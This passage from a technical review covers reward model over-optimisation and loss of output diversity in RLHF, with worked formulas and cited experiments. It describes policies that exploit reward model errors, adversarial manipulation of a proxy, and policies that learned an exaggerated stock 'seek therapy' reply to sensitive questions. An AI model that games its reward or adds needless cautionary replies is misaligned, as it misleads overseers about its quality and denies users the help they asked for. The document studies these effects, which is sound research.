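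Neither result contradicts the early-stopping finding. A penalty that only limits how far training moves the policy leaves the proxy as faulty as before, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection on theoretical grounds.

### A second judge trained on separate data

Researchers can look for over-optimisation in human data without a gold model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split Anthropic's human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They ran RLHF against one model and scored the policies with the other as a held-out test.

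The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model's score was lower. The researchers tried policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter model. These results, which used human labels, match what Gao and colleagues found about proxy size.

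The training data may partly explain why the scores separate at the high end. Very good responses are rare in the data, and the reward models predicted labellers' choices less accurately when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues saw this as a reason to keep collecting comparisons as the policy improves. Their KL penalty can't have restrained the policy much, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Its weight was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed under 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward.

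The test can catch mistakes that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data, but not mistakes that both models learn. Bai and colleagues caution that their two models may fail together. Shared mistakes may also be why the second reward model in the SuperHF project gave so little warning. A gap between the two scores, like one between proxy and gold scores, doesn't by itself show that quality has fallen.

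### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer could train several and distrust any response on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Here is how the three rules treat two invented responses:

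| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits an error in one model | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 4.8 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Sound answer | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Training on the mean would favour the bad response, because a single score that is far too high is enough to raise its mean. The other two rules favour the sound response.

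In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong, whereas using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to do the same.

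Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data for two of its three tasks. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would share its weaknesses. So they pretrained five versions of T5, an open Google language model, at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

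The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on test data would be equally robust to optimisation, but these results make that less likely.

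Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The five proxies of Coste and colleagues shared their pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, scores from a larger reward model kept for evaluation often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles with varied pretraining, but it still happened with those ensembles when their reward models were small.

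Some habits got past every ensemble:

- The share of assistant answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the post doubled too.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

In each case, every model in the ensemble rewarded the habit. If five models have all learned to associate lists with good answers, they will all give a pointless list a high score. The mean and the lowest score are then high and the variance is small, so no rule for combining the scores helps. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between the models is a fair guide to uncertainty near their training data, but far from that data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. The lists are also a mild case of sameness across prompts, since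 answers to unrelated questions were converging on one format.

Many later papers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of one network, train small add-on modules or average the weights of several models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the early examples varied only the fine-tuning, so they lack the more useful source of variety.

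### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also stop periodically, collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model before going on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would imply for this. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and every new proxy has the same α and β. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they give

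R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, one continuous run to 403 nats ends with no gain. Four rounds over the same total distance gain about 8.4, nearly four times the peak of the single run, because each round stops before its own peak. Gao and colleagues were cautious about the formula, which assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. They expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

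Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero at a KL of about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL when the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. But the improvements shrank and had largely levelled off after three rounds, whereas the formula implies that every round helps as much as the first. A little over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers did.

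Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably in part because it provided more data. The first proxy was trained on about 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the threshold Gao and colleagues had found with other models, and the last on about 4,000. But proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first, so data on what the policy currently writes helps too. Averaging the successive reward models, or their weights, had no clear advantage over using the newest one, although ensembles did relatively better with larger proxies.

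The most reliable starting policy for each round was the supervised model, even though returning to it discarded the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, despite the fresh comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy after prolonged optimisation. A policy that is nearly certain of its next token rarely produces an alternative, so a better reward model has little to reinforce. Here the loss of variety made the text monotonous and also stopped later training from repairing the damage. Interpolating between the over-optimised policy and its starting point helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

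The formula assumes that each round stops at a modest distance, but these policies had already over-optimised when the next round began, so the experiment doesn't quite test it. The result still suggests that a developer who plans to continue from the same policy should stop early.

### What the gold score misses

A gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgement, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, the proxy picked a description of a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored that at 0.55, so by the experiment's standard it was the better answer.

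The laws describe averages over many questions, and Gao and colleagues point out that scores for a single question are noisy. They list the gap between gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of the work. The human preference curve for the 2020 summariser has the same rise and fall, so the general shape doesn't depend on having a model as the judge, though the position of the peak might.

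Errors that the gold model shares with its proxies can also hide over-optimisation. In the original experiment, the gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, and any flaw they shared would raise both curves together. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a reward model trained on the same data as the proxies, and then with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 judgements showed more over-optimisation, so experiments with closely related models probably understate the harm.

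The laws also contain no term for variety. The gold model, like its proxies, scores one response at a time, so a policy can reach its highest gold score after losing most of the variety in its responses. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A cautious stock reply is easy to learn and gets a good harmlessness score on almost any sensitive prompt.

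## What theory predicts about collapse

The usual training objective would push a policy towards fewer kinds of response even if every reward score were perfect. Errors in the reward separately lower the quality of responses. Theory helps to separate these effects by showing what the objective and the reward errors would each do on their own.

### Maximising reward alone

For a single prompt, a policy trained without a KL penalty maximises

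J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

A policy's expected reward is the average of the scores of its possible responses, weighted by the probability of each, so it cannot exceed the highest score. If a prompt has three possible responses, scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, a policy that gives each with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.8. Moving probability from either of the other responses to the first raises the average, so the policy reaches the maximum of 1.0 only if it always gives the first response.

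A policy that maximises average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent it. If the task is to tell jokes, for example, any probability given to the second-best joke lowers the average reward, even if that joke is nearly as funny as the best. If several responses tie for the top score, the average is the same however the probability is divided among them, so the objective does not favour keeping them all.

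Korbak and colleagues argue that the spread of a model's answers matters even when someone wants only the best translation or summary, because it carries useful information about the model's uncertainty. They also argue that the single most likely output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution can improve on it. The case for preserving the spread is stronger still for poems or pet names, where people may want several different answers.

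The result applies directly to runs without a KL penalty, including most of those by Gao and colleagues. Such runs keep some variety only because they stop before reaching the optimum.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a penalty of weight β, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

To find the best policy, define a candidate

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

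r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In their account, RLHF can preserve a model's fluency and diversity because of the penalty.

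How much diversity survives depends on β. For any two responses a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the three responses in the example start out equally likely, their shares under the best policy are:

| β | Scored 1.0 | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

A score difference of 0.1 means a labeller would choose the first response over the second about 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, that slight preference becomes odds of 22,000 to 1, so users would almost never see the second response, even if it is perfectly good. The 0.1 difference could easily be noise in the reward model.

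*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the starting policy did. That is correct, but the probability can be tiny, about 2 in 10^22 for the third response at β = 0.01.

The formula gives the end point of ideal training. A real run may stop well before that point, so severe collapse is possible at a very low β but not certain.

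### The direction of the penalty

Researchers disagree about how much of mode collapse is due to the kind of KL divergence in the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) treats the standard one, KL(π‖π₀), as mode-seeking and proposes other divergences to protect variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute that the direction of the KL divergence determines whether collapse occurs. They find that when β is low or rewards are equal, the best policy under either direction tends to concentrate on a few responses.

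The example of the three responses supports part of each view. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, derive the best update under the reversed penalty, KL(π₀‖π):

π*(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1 the shares are about 71%, 23% and 6%, and at β = 0.01 they are 96%, 3% and 0.7%. Both penalties favour the top response heavily, but under the reversed one the others lose share roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. This fits the good results that Mukobi and colleagues had with the reversed penalty in SuperHF.

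When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential factor in the formula cancels and the best policy keeps their starting odds. If one correct answer was 1,000 times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. Neither penalty creates variety that the starting policy lacked. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which rescales the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all the high-scoring kinds of response.

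### When labellers disagree

A low β also distorts the balance between people who disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask what happens when the reward model represents labellers' preferences exactly. In the standard model of comparisons, the odds that labellers choose a over b are e^(r(a) − r(b)). Combining this with the previous formula gives

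policy odds = starting odds × (labeller odds)^(1/β)

Xiao and colleagues give an example in which labellers split 51% to 49% between two responses. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often, the best policy reproduces the labellers' split when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. It gives the majority's choice 60% of the time at β = 0.1, 98% of the time at β = 0.01, and always when there is no penalty. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the minority's view effectively vanishes.

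The starting policy can also skew the result. If it favoured the minority's choice by 9 to 1, then even at β = 1 the best policy would give the majority's choice only about 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early doesn't remove it entirely either, because training still moves the policy towards a skewed target.

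Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which makes the best policy proportional to e^r. This is the earlier formula with β = 1 and a uniform starting distribution. A uniform distribution over all possible strings is mostly gibberish, and Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they replaced their KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language.

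The method was tested with PPO on two open models by measuring the KL divergence between each trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, so the result shows that it works as intended but not that users would prefer the outputs.

Preference matching also has drawbacks. Suppose one excellent response scores 5 and 1,000 poor ones score 0. The excellent response has a weight of e^5, or about 148, against a total of 1,000 for the poor ones, so it gets only 13% of the probability. And when a minority of labellers is wrong about a fact, reproducing its share makes the model worse. Preference matching makes most sense for questions of taste and opinion.

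### Two kinds of Goodhart effect

In all of these cases the reward is correct and only variety is lost. Quality falls only if the reward contains an error, and the type of error matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional and extremal mechanisms are central here.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an error. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, responses with U = 4 have an average quality of 2, and those with U = 8 have an average quality of 4. Average quality therefore keeps rising with the score, but only half as fast, because error accounts for the other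 half of the gain.

The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion. Since e^((V+X)/β) equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), reweighting for an independent error X doesn't change the distribution of V. At any given β, the policy reaches the same average quality as it would under a perfect reward, and the error only adds KL divergence. Independent, bell-shaped error can therefore widen the gap between proxy and gold scores, but it can't make the gold score fall.

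Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation leaves the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose the summaries in the training data run from 20 to 50 words, and the longer ones are better. A reward model that has learned to favour length may give its top score to a rambling summary of 500 words. The error is no longer independent of quality. It is largest where quality is low, so raising the score now lowers quality. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolation, and warns that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues thought their curves turned down mainly because the reward model was scoring unfamiliar text.

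The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal case, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer would not improve it. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look like the regressional one in their experiments. In the adversarial case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for models that could.

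### Errors with heavy tails

Independent error is more harmful when very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, quality falls as scores rise among the highest scores. An extreme score is then more likely to reflect an unusually large error than extreme quality.

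Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what a KL penalty can do about this. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, the sum Z in the formula is infinite, so no best policy exists. They prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL.

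These policies behave as before, except that they rarely write a very high-scoring text. Each row below describes a hypothetical policy that gains about 10 in average reward this way. In the power-law column, the chance that the starting policy exceeds a score of x is 1/x³. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.

| Score of the rare text | How often the policy writes it | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, bell-curve tail (nats) |
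|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

With the power-law tail, the policy can make the same gain in reward at a smaller KL divergence by shifting probability to more extreme texts. If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality isn't, quality can rise only slightly, if at all, at such a small KL divergence, so almost all of the gain is error. This part of the proof doesn't assume that error and quality are independent.

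The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, KL is more likely to grow with the reward, which could allow quality to improve. They are more worried about runs that hold KL near a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A bounded reward would rule the problem out. More reassuringly, they also prove that if both parts of the reward are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises quality without limit.

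To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

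The tests are decent evidence against the worst case, but they covered only two reward models and a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of its error, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

If the errors are light-tailed, the reassuring theorem would seem to rule out the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. About one response in 800 then scores above 6 because of error, while about one in a billion does so because of its quality, so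 almost all responses with such high scores are mediocre. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a general treatment that doesn't assume independence.

There is also evidence that the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. If they were, selecting for high scores couldn't favour low quality, because a better response needs less error in its favour to reach any given score. Independent errors, however heavy their tails, can therefore waste optimisation but can't leave a policy worse than it started. Gold scores below zero, and a reward that is anti-correlated with labellers' choices, mean that the error is larger for worse text.

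### Accounts of collapse from 2026

Two papers from 2026 look for the cause of collapse in the course of training instead of its end point. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a policy samples its common responses more often, so those responses get more updates. With p for a response's current probability and a for its advantage (its score minus the policy's current average), they show that an idealised form of training follows

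d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose two good answers score 1 and currently have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while bad answers score 0 and make up the rest. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.5, but each answer's push is its advantage multiplied by its probability, which gives 0.15 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The gap in probability between them therefore grows, although the two are equally good.

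This goes beyond the formula for reward alone, which leaves ties unresolved. But the claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong, because if every answer scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In the example with bad answers, the advantages shrink as the bad answers disappear. Solving the equation shows that the ratio between the two good answers eventually grows at most linearly with training time, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth.

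They also state that the equation holds with or without KL regularisation, but their proof covers only the objective without it. The KL penalty subtracts β log(p/π₀) from each score, so an answer loses reward when its probability rises above its starting value. The policy stops changing at π*, where answers with equal reward have the same odds relative to each other as they did at the start. Elsewhere, they say the penalty opposes collapse, which is closer to what the mathematics implies.

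Their grid experiment is harder to explain by the end point alone. Two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with an entropy bonus found both, then chose the outcome with 35 paths almost every time. Choosing evenly among all the paths would have led to the other outcome about 17% of the time, so something in the training process must have nearly eliminated it.

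The proposed remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch, so that each outcome's share of responses becomes proportional to its reward. On reasoning tasks with several valid answers, this recovered 44% to 90% of them, compared with 10% to 32% for the standard method. But it requires recognising when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy for a final answer and hard for an essay. It also suits learned rewards poorly, because their zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 would give shares of 42%, 38% and 21%, but adding 5 to each score would make the shares nearly equal.

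Huang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to accumulated random variation. They begin with a policy that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them, with a reward of 1 for every response. On average an update changes nothing, but each one moves the policy slightly at random. Suppose a 50–50 choice between two answers becomes 60–40, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's average share is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next round samples from the changed policy, so nothing restores the original split.

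The proof that entropy falls on average requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters over every possible update. In the simplest case, where a single log-odds parameter governs two answers, this condition holds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82%. The theorem therefore explains the initial loss of variety better than it explains complete collapse.

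Experiments support the idea that random variation in training updates contributes to the loss of entropy. Huang and colleagues gave every response a reward of −1, which penalises common responses most often. This should have increased variety if extra updates for common responses were the only cause of collapse, but entropy still tended to fall, in rare but large drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce the random variation by subtracting an estimate of the expected reward slowed the loss of entropy while reaching similar rewards.

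Their analysis also shows that policy entropy can fall without any loss of variety among correct responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, total entropy is roughly an average of the entropy among correct responses and the entropy among incorrect ones, weighted by accuracy. Suppose these are 20 and 60 nats. Raising accuracy from 30% to 70% then lowers total entropy by 16 nats, even if neither group changes. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise only drift among the correct responses, and report that this reduces accuracy less than a standard KL penalty does.

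Their reinforcement learning analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards, where ties are very common and the formula for π* predicts no change in the odds between correct answers. If diversity among those answers still falls, accumulated variation and extra updates for common answers can explain the loss. Learned rewards seldom tie, and with a low β the formula already predicts severe concentration, so in that setting the new accounts help explain the speed and route of collapse more than its cause.

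### Telling a wrong reward from a narrowing objective

A run can suffer from both problems, but they lead to different expectations:

| Question | If the reward is wrong | If the objective removes diversity |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the gold score late in training? | It falls, if the error is larger for worse text | It can stay high while variety shrinks |
| Which responses survive? | Those that exploit the error, including bad ones | Good ones, chosen by small score differences or by how common they were at the start |
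| Does a more accurate reward model help? | Yes | Quality may improve, but variety still shrinks |
| Do checkable answers prevent the problem? | Mostly | No |
| Where does sameness appear? | Across prompts, if the error is the same for every prompt | Among responses to one prompt |

The last row follows because the best policy is worked out separately for each prompt. A narrowing objective alone would favour one answer about kettles and a different one about parking fines. The same phrase would appear in both only if the reward or the starting policy favoured it whatever the prompt. As with the wedding parties, that preference need not be an error.

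Weakening the penalty by lowering β makes both problems worse, so a collapse at low β isn't evidence for one over the other. Repeating the run with different random seeds would give better evidence about the role of chance. The reward or the starting policy is the likely cause if every run settles on the same template, while accumulated random variation is the better explanation if the templates differ.

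## Measuring the loss of diversity

If the training objective removes variety even when the reward is accurate, successful models should show the loss as well as failed runs, and researchers find that they do. The size of the loss is harder to determine because each measure of diversity counts something different. The evidence on which stage of training causes it is mixed.

### What the measures count

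The simplest measures count words. A distinct n-gram score is the share of runs of n consecutive words in a set of responses that are different. The two suggestions for a tabby cat from earlier, "Tiger, for the stripes" and "You could call her Tiger, because of her stripes", contain 13 words, 10 of them different, so they score 77% for n = 1. The pair "Tiger, for the stripes" and "Marmalade, for the colour" offers two names instead of one but scores only 75%. Because longer texts reuse common words more often, many researchers instead divide the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. This corrects for length but still counts a synonym as new content.

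Embedding measures compare the meaning of responses. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. N-gram and embedding scores can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On story prompts, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the pretrained model and its finished reasoning version, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to suspect collapse when response entropy, the share of unique n-grams and the spread of rewards all fall together, but a developer who waited for all three would have missed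 this case because the n-gram score rose.

Two responses to the same prompt have fairly similar embeddings however different their ideas are, because they share a topic and usually a format. Another measure uses a model to classify whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and gives a higher diversity score for more contradictions. This measure can't distinguish a range of opinions from inconsistency.

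Researchers can also count ideas directly. A person or another language model assigns each response to an idea, and the effective number of ideas is e^H, where H = −Σ p log p and p is each idea's share of the responses. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2, but so, approximately, does one idea with 87% of the responses and ten others with 1.3% each, so researchers should also report the largest share. The count also depends on whether the labeller treats a river and a stream as the same idea. The Vendi score, a related measure, estimates the effective number from embeddings without labels.

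Any of these measures, written D below, can apply to one prompt or to many:

per-input diversity = average over prompts of D(all responses to that prompt)

cross-input diversity = D(one response to each prompt)

Cross-input diversity scores start high because the prompts differ. They would hardly fall if every response opened with the same stock phrase and followed it with fifty words of relevant advice. A small drop can therefore matter, and a stable score is only weak evidence that diversity has been preserved.

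### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of adapting LLaMA-7B. For summarisation, they reused the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They built a supervised model, a best-of-16 sampler on top of it, and a policy trained by PPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05. For instruction following, they used existing LLaMA-7B models from the AlpacaFarm research project. GPT-4 judged quality, and on Reddit summaries it agreed with the human labels 71.7% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other.

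To test generalisation, the researchers gave the summarisers news articles, which were absent from their fine-tuning data. Best-of-16 scored highest on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. All three dropped by similar amounts on news, so RLHF's lead over supervised fine-tuning there reflected its higher score on Reddit posts. On unfamiliar instructions with several steps, RLHF held up much better than supervised fine-tuning.

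For diversity, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF scored much lower than supervised fine-tuning on n-grams and embeddings, though not on contradictions. They repeated the comparison with OPT, another open model family. These are the scores for the version closest in size to LLaMA-7B:

| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams, one prompt | 0.79 | 0.07 |
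| Embeddings, one prompt | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| N-grams, across prompts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The 16 summaries of one post had become nearly identical, while summaries of different posts differed as much as before. Theory predicts this pattern for a narrowing objective. In LLaMA, though, diversity across prompts fell slightly, and Kirk and colleagues present this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes collapse across prompts. That finding is much less secure than their result for single prompts, because the largest OPT model showed a tie.

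The best-of-16 sampler used the same reward model, but its n-gram and embedding scores across prompts were at least as high as the supervised LLaMA model's. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model alone can't explain the drop. That may be right, but the two methods optimised against the reward model to very different degrees. Best-of-16 moves the distribution by about 1.8 nats, while the 2020 summariser with the same penalty weight ended 19 nats from its start.

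Kirk and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that heavier penalties gave less diversity per prompt and generally worse summaries. They had expected that a heavier penalty might preserve variety. The formula for the best policy also implies that it should, since at a weight of 1 the best policy is only a mild reweighting of the starting one. These runs probably didn't end near their best policies, and something during training removed the variety. The random drift that Huang and colleagues describe is one possible cause, but nobody has tested it on these runs.

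The diversity result also applies only to summaries. In early experiments on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between models, and they suspected that their measures worked better on short texts. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's supervised model had learned from the responses of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, so the model's output may already have been less varied before its own reinforcement learning.

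### Four ways to describe Grace Hopper

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and Meta's chat version of it for 100 invented customers each. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers covered six types and were all between 28 and 35, and nearly all of them were women.

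Mohammadi then had each model continue "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the chat model's texts formed four separate clusters, while the base model's were scattered. The average similarity between texts, based on weighted word counts rather than meanings, was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model. In a third test, with a prompt about a start-up's chief executive, entropy over the five most likely next tokens averaged 0.96 bits for the chat model and 1.48 bits for the base model.

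In a follow-up, Mohammadi took one of the chat model's usual descriptions of Hopper, changed "She was" to "She was not", and let the model continue. After a few improbable tokens to accommodate the "not", the text returned to one of its usual versions. The name "attractor states" comes from this result, since an attractor in physics is a state to which a system returns after a small push. The base model showed nothing similar even at low temperature, which suggests that the chat model's behaviour is more than a stronger preference for likely words.

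Mohammadi gives examples of the return but no rate, so it is unclear how often it happens. Maps of this type can also exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The paper attributes the change to RLHF, but Meta had also given the chat model supervised fine-tuning. The experiments include no model from between the two stages, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The essay on text-davinci-002 wrongly attributed that model's behaviour to RLHF.

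### The river of time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. For the 25 models that the main paper reports, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in advertisements for a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or text copied from other models as possible causes, but could not test this because of the developers' secrecy.

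In the best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, their answers appeared to form two groups, a larger one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 more recent models. They used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In the new data, 80.5% mentioned a river. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not the two clusters originally described, but 90% of answers sharing a metaphor is still very little variety. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

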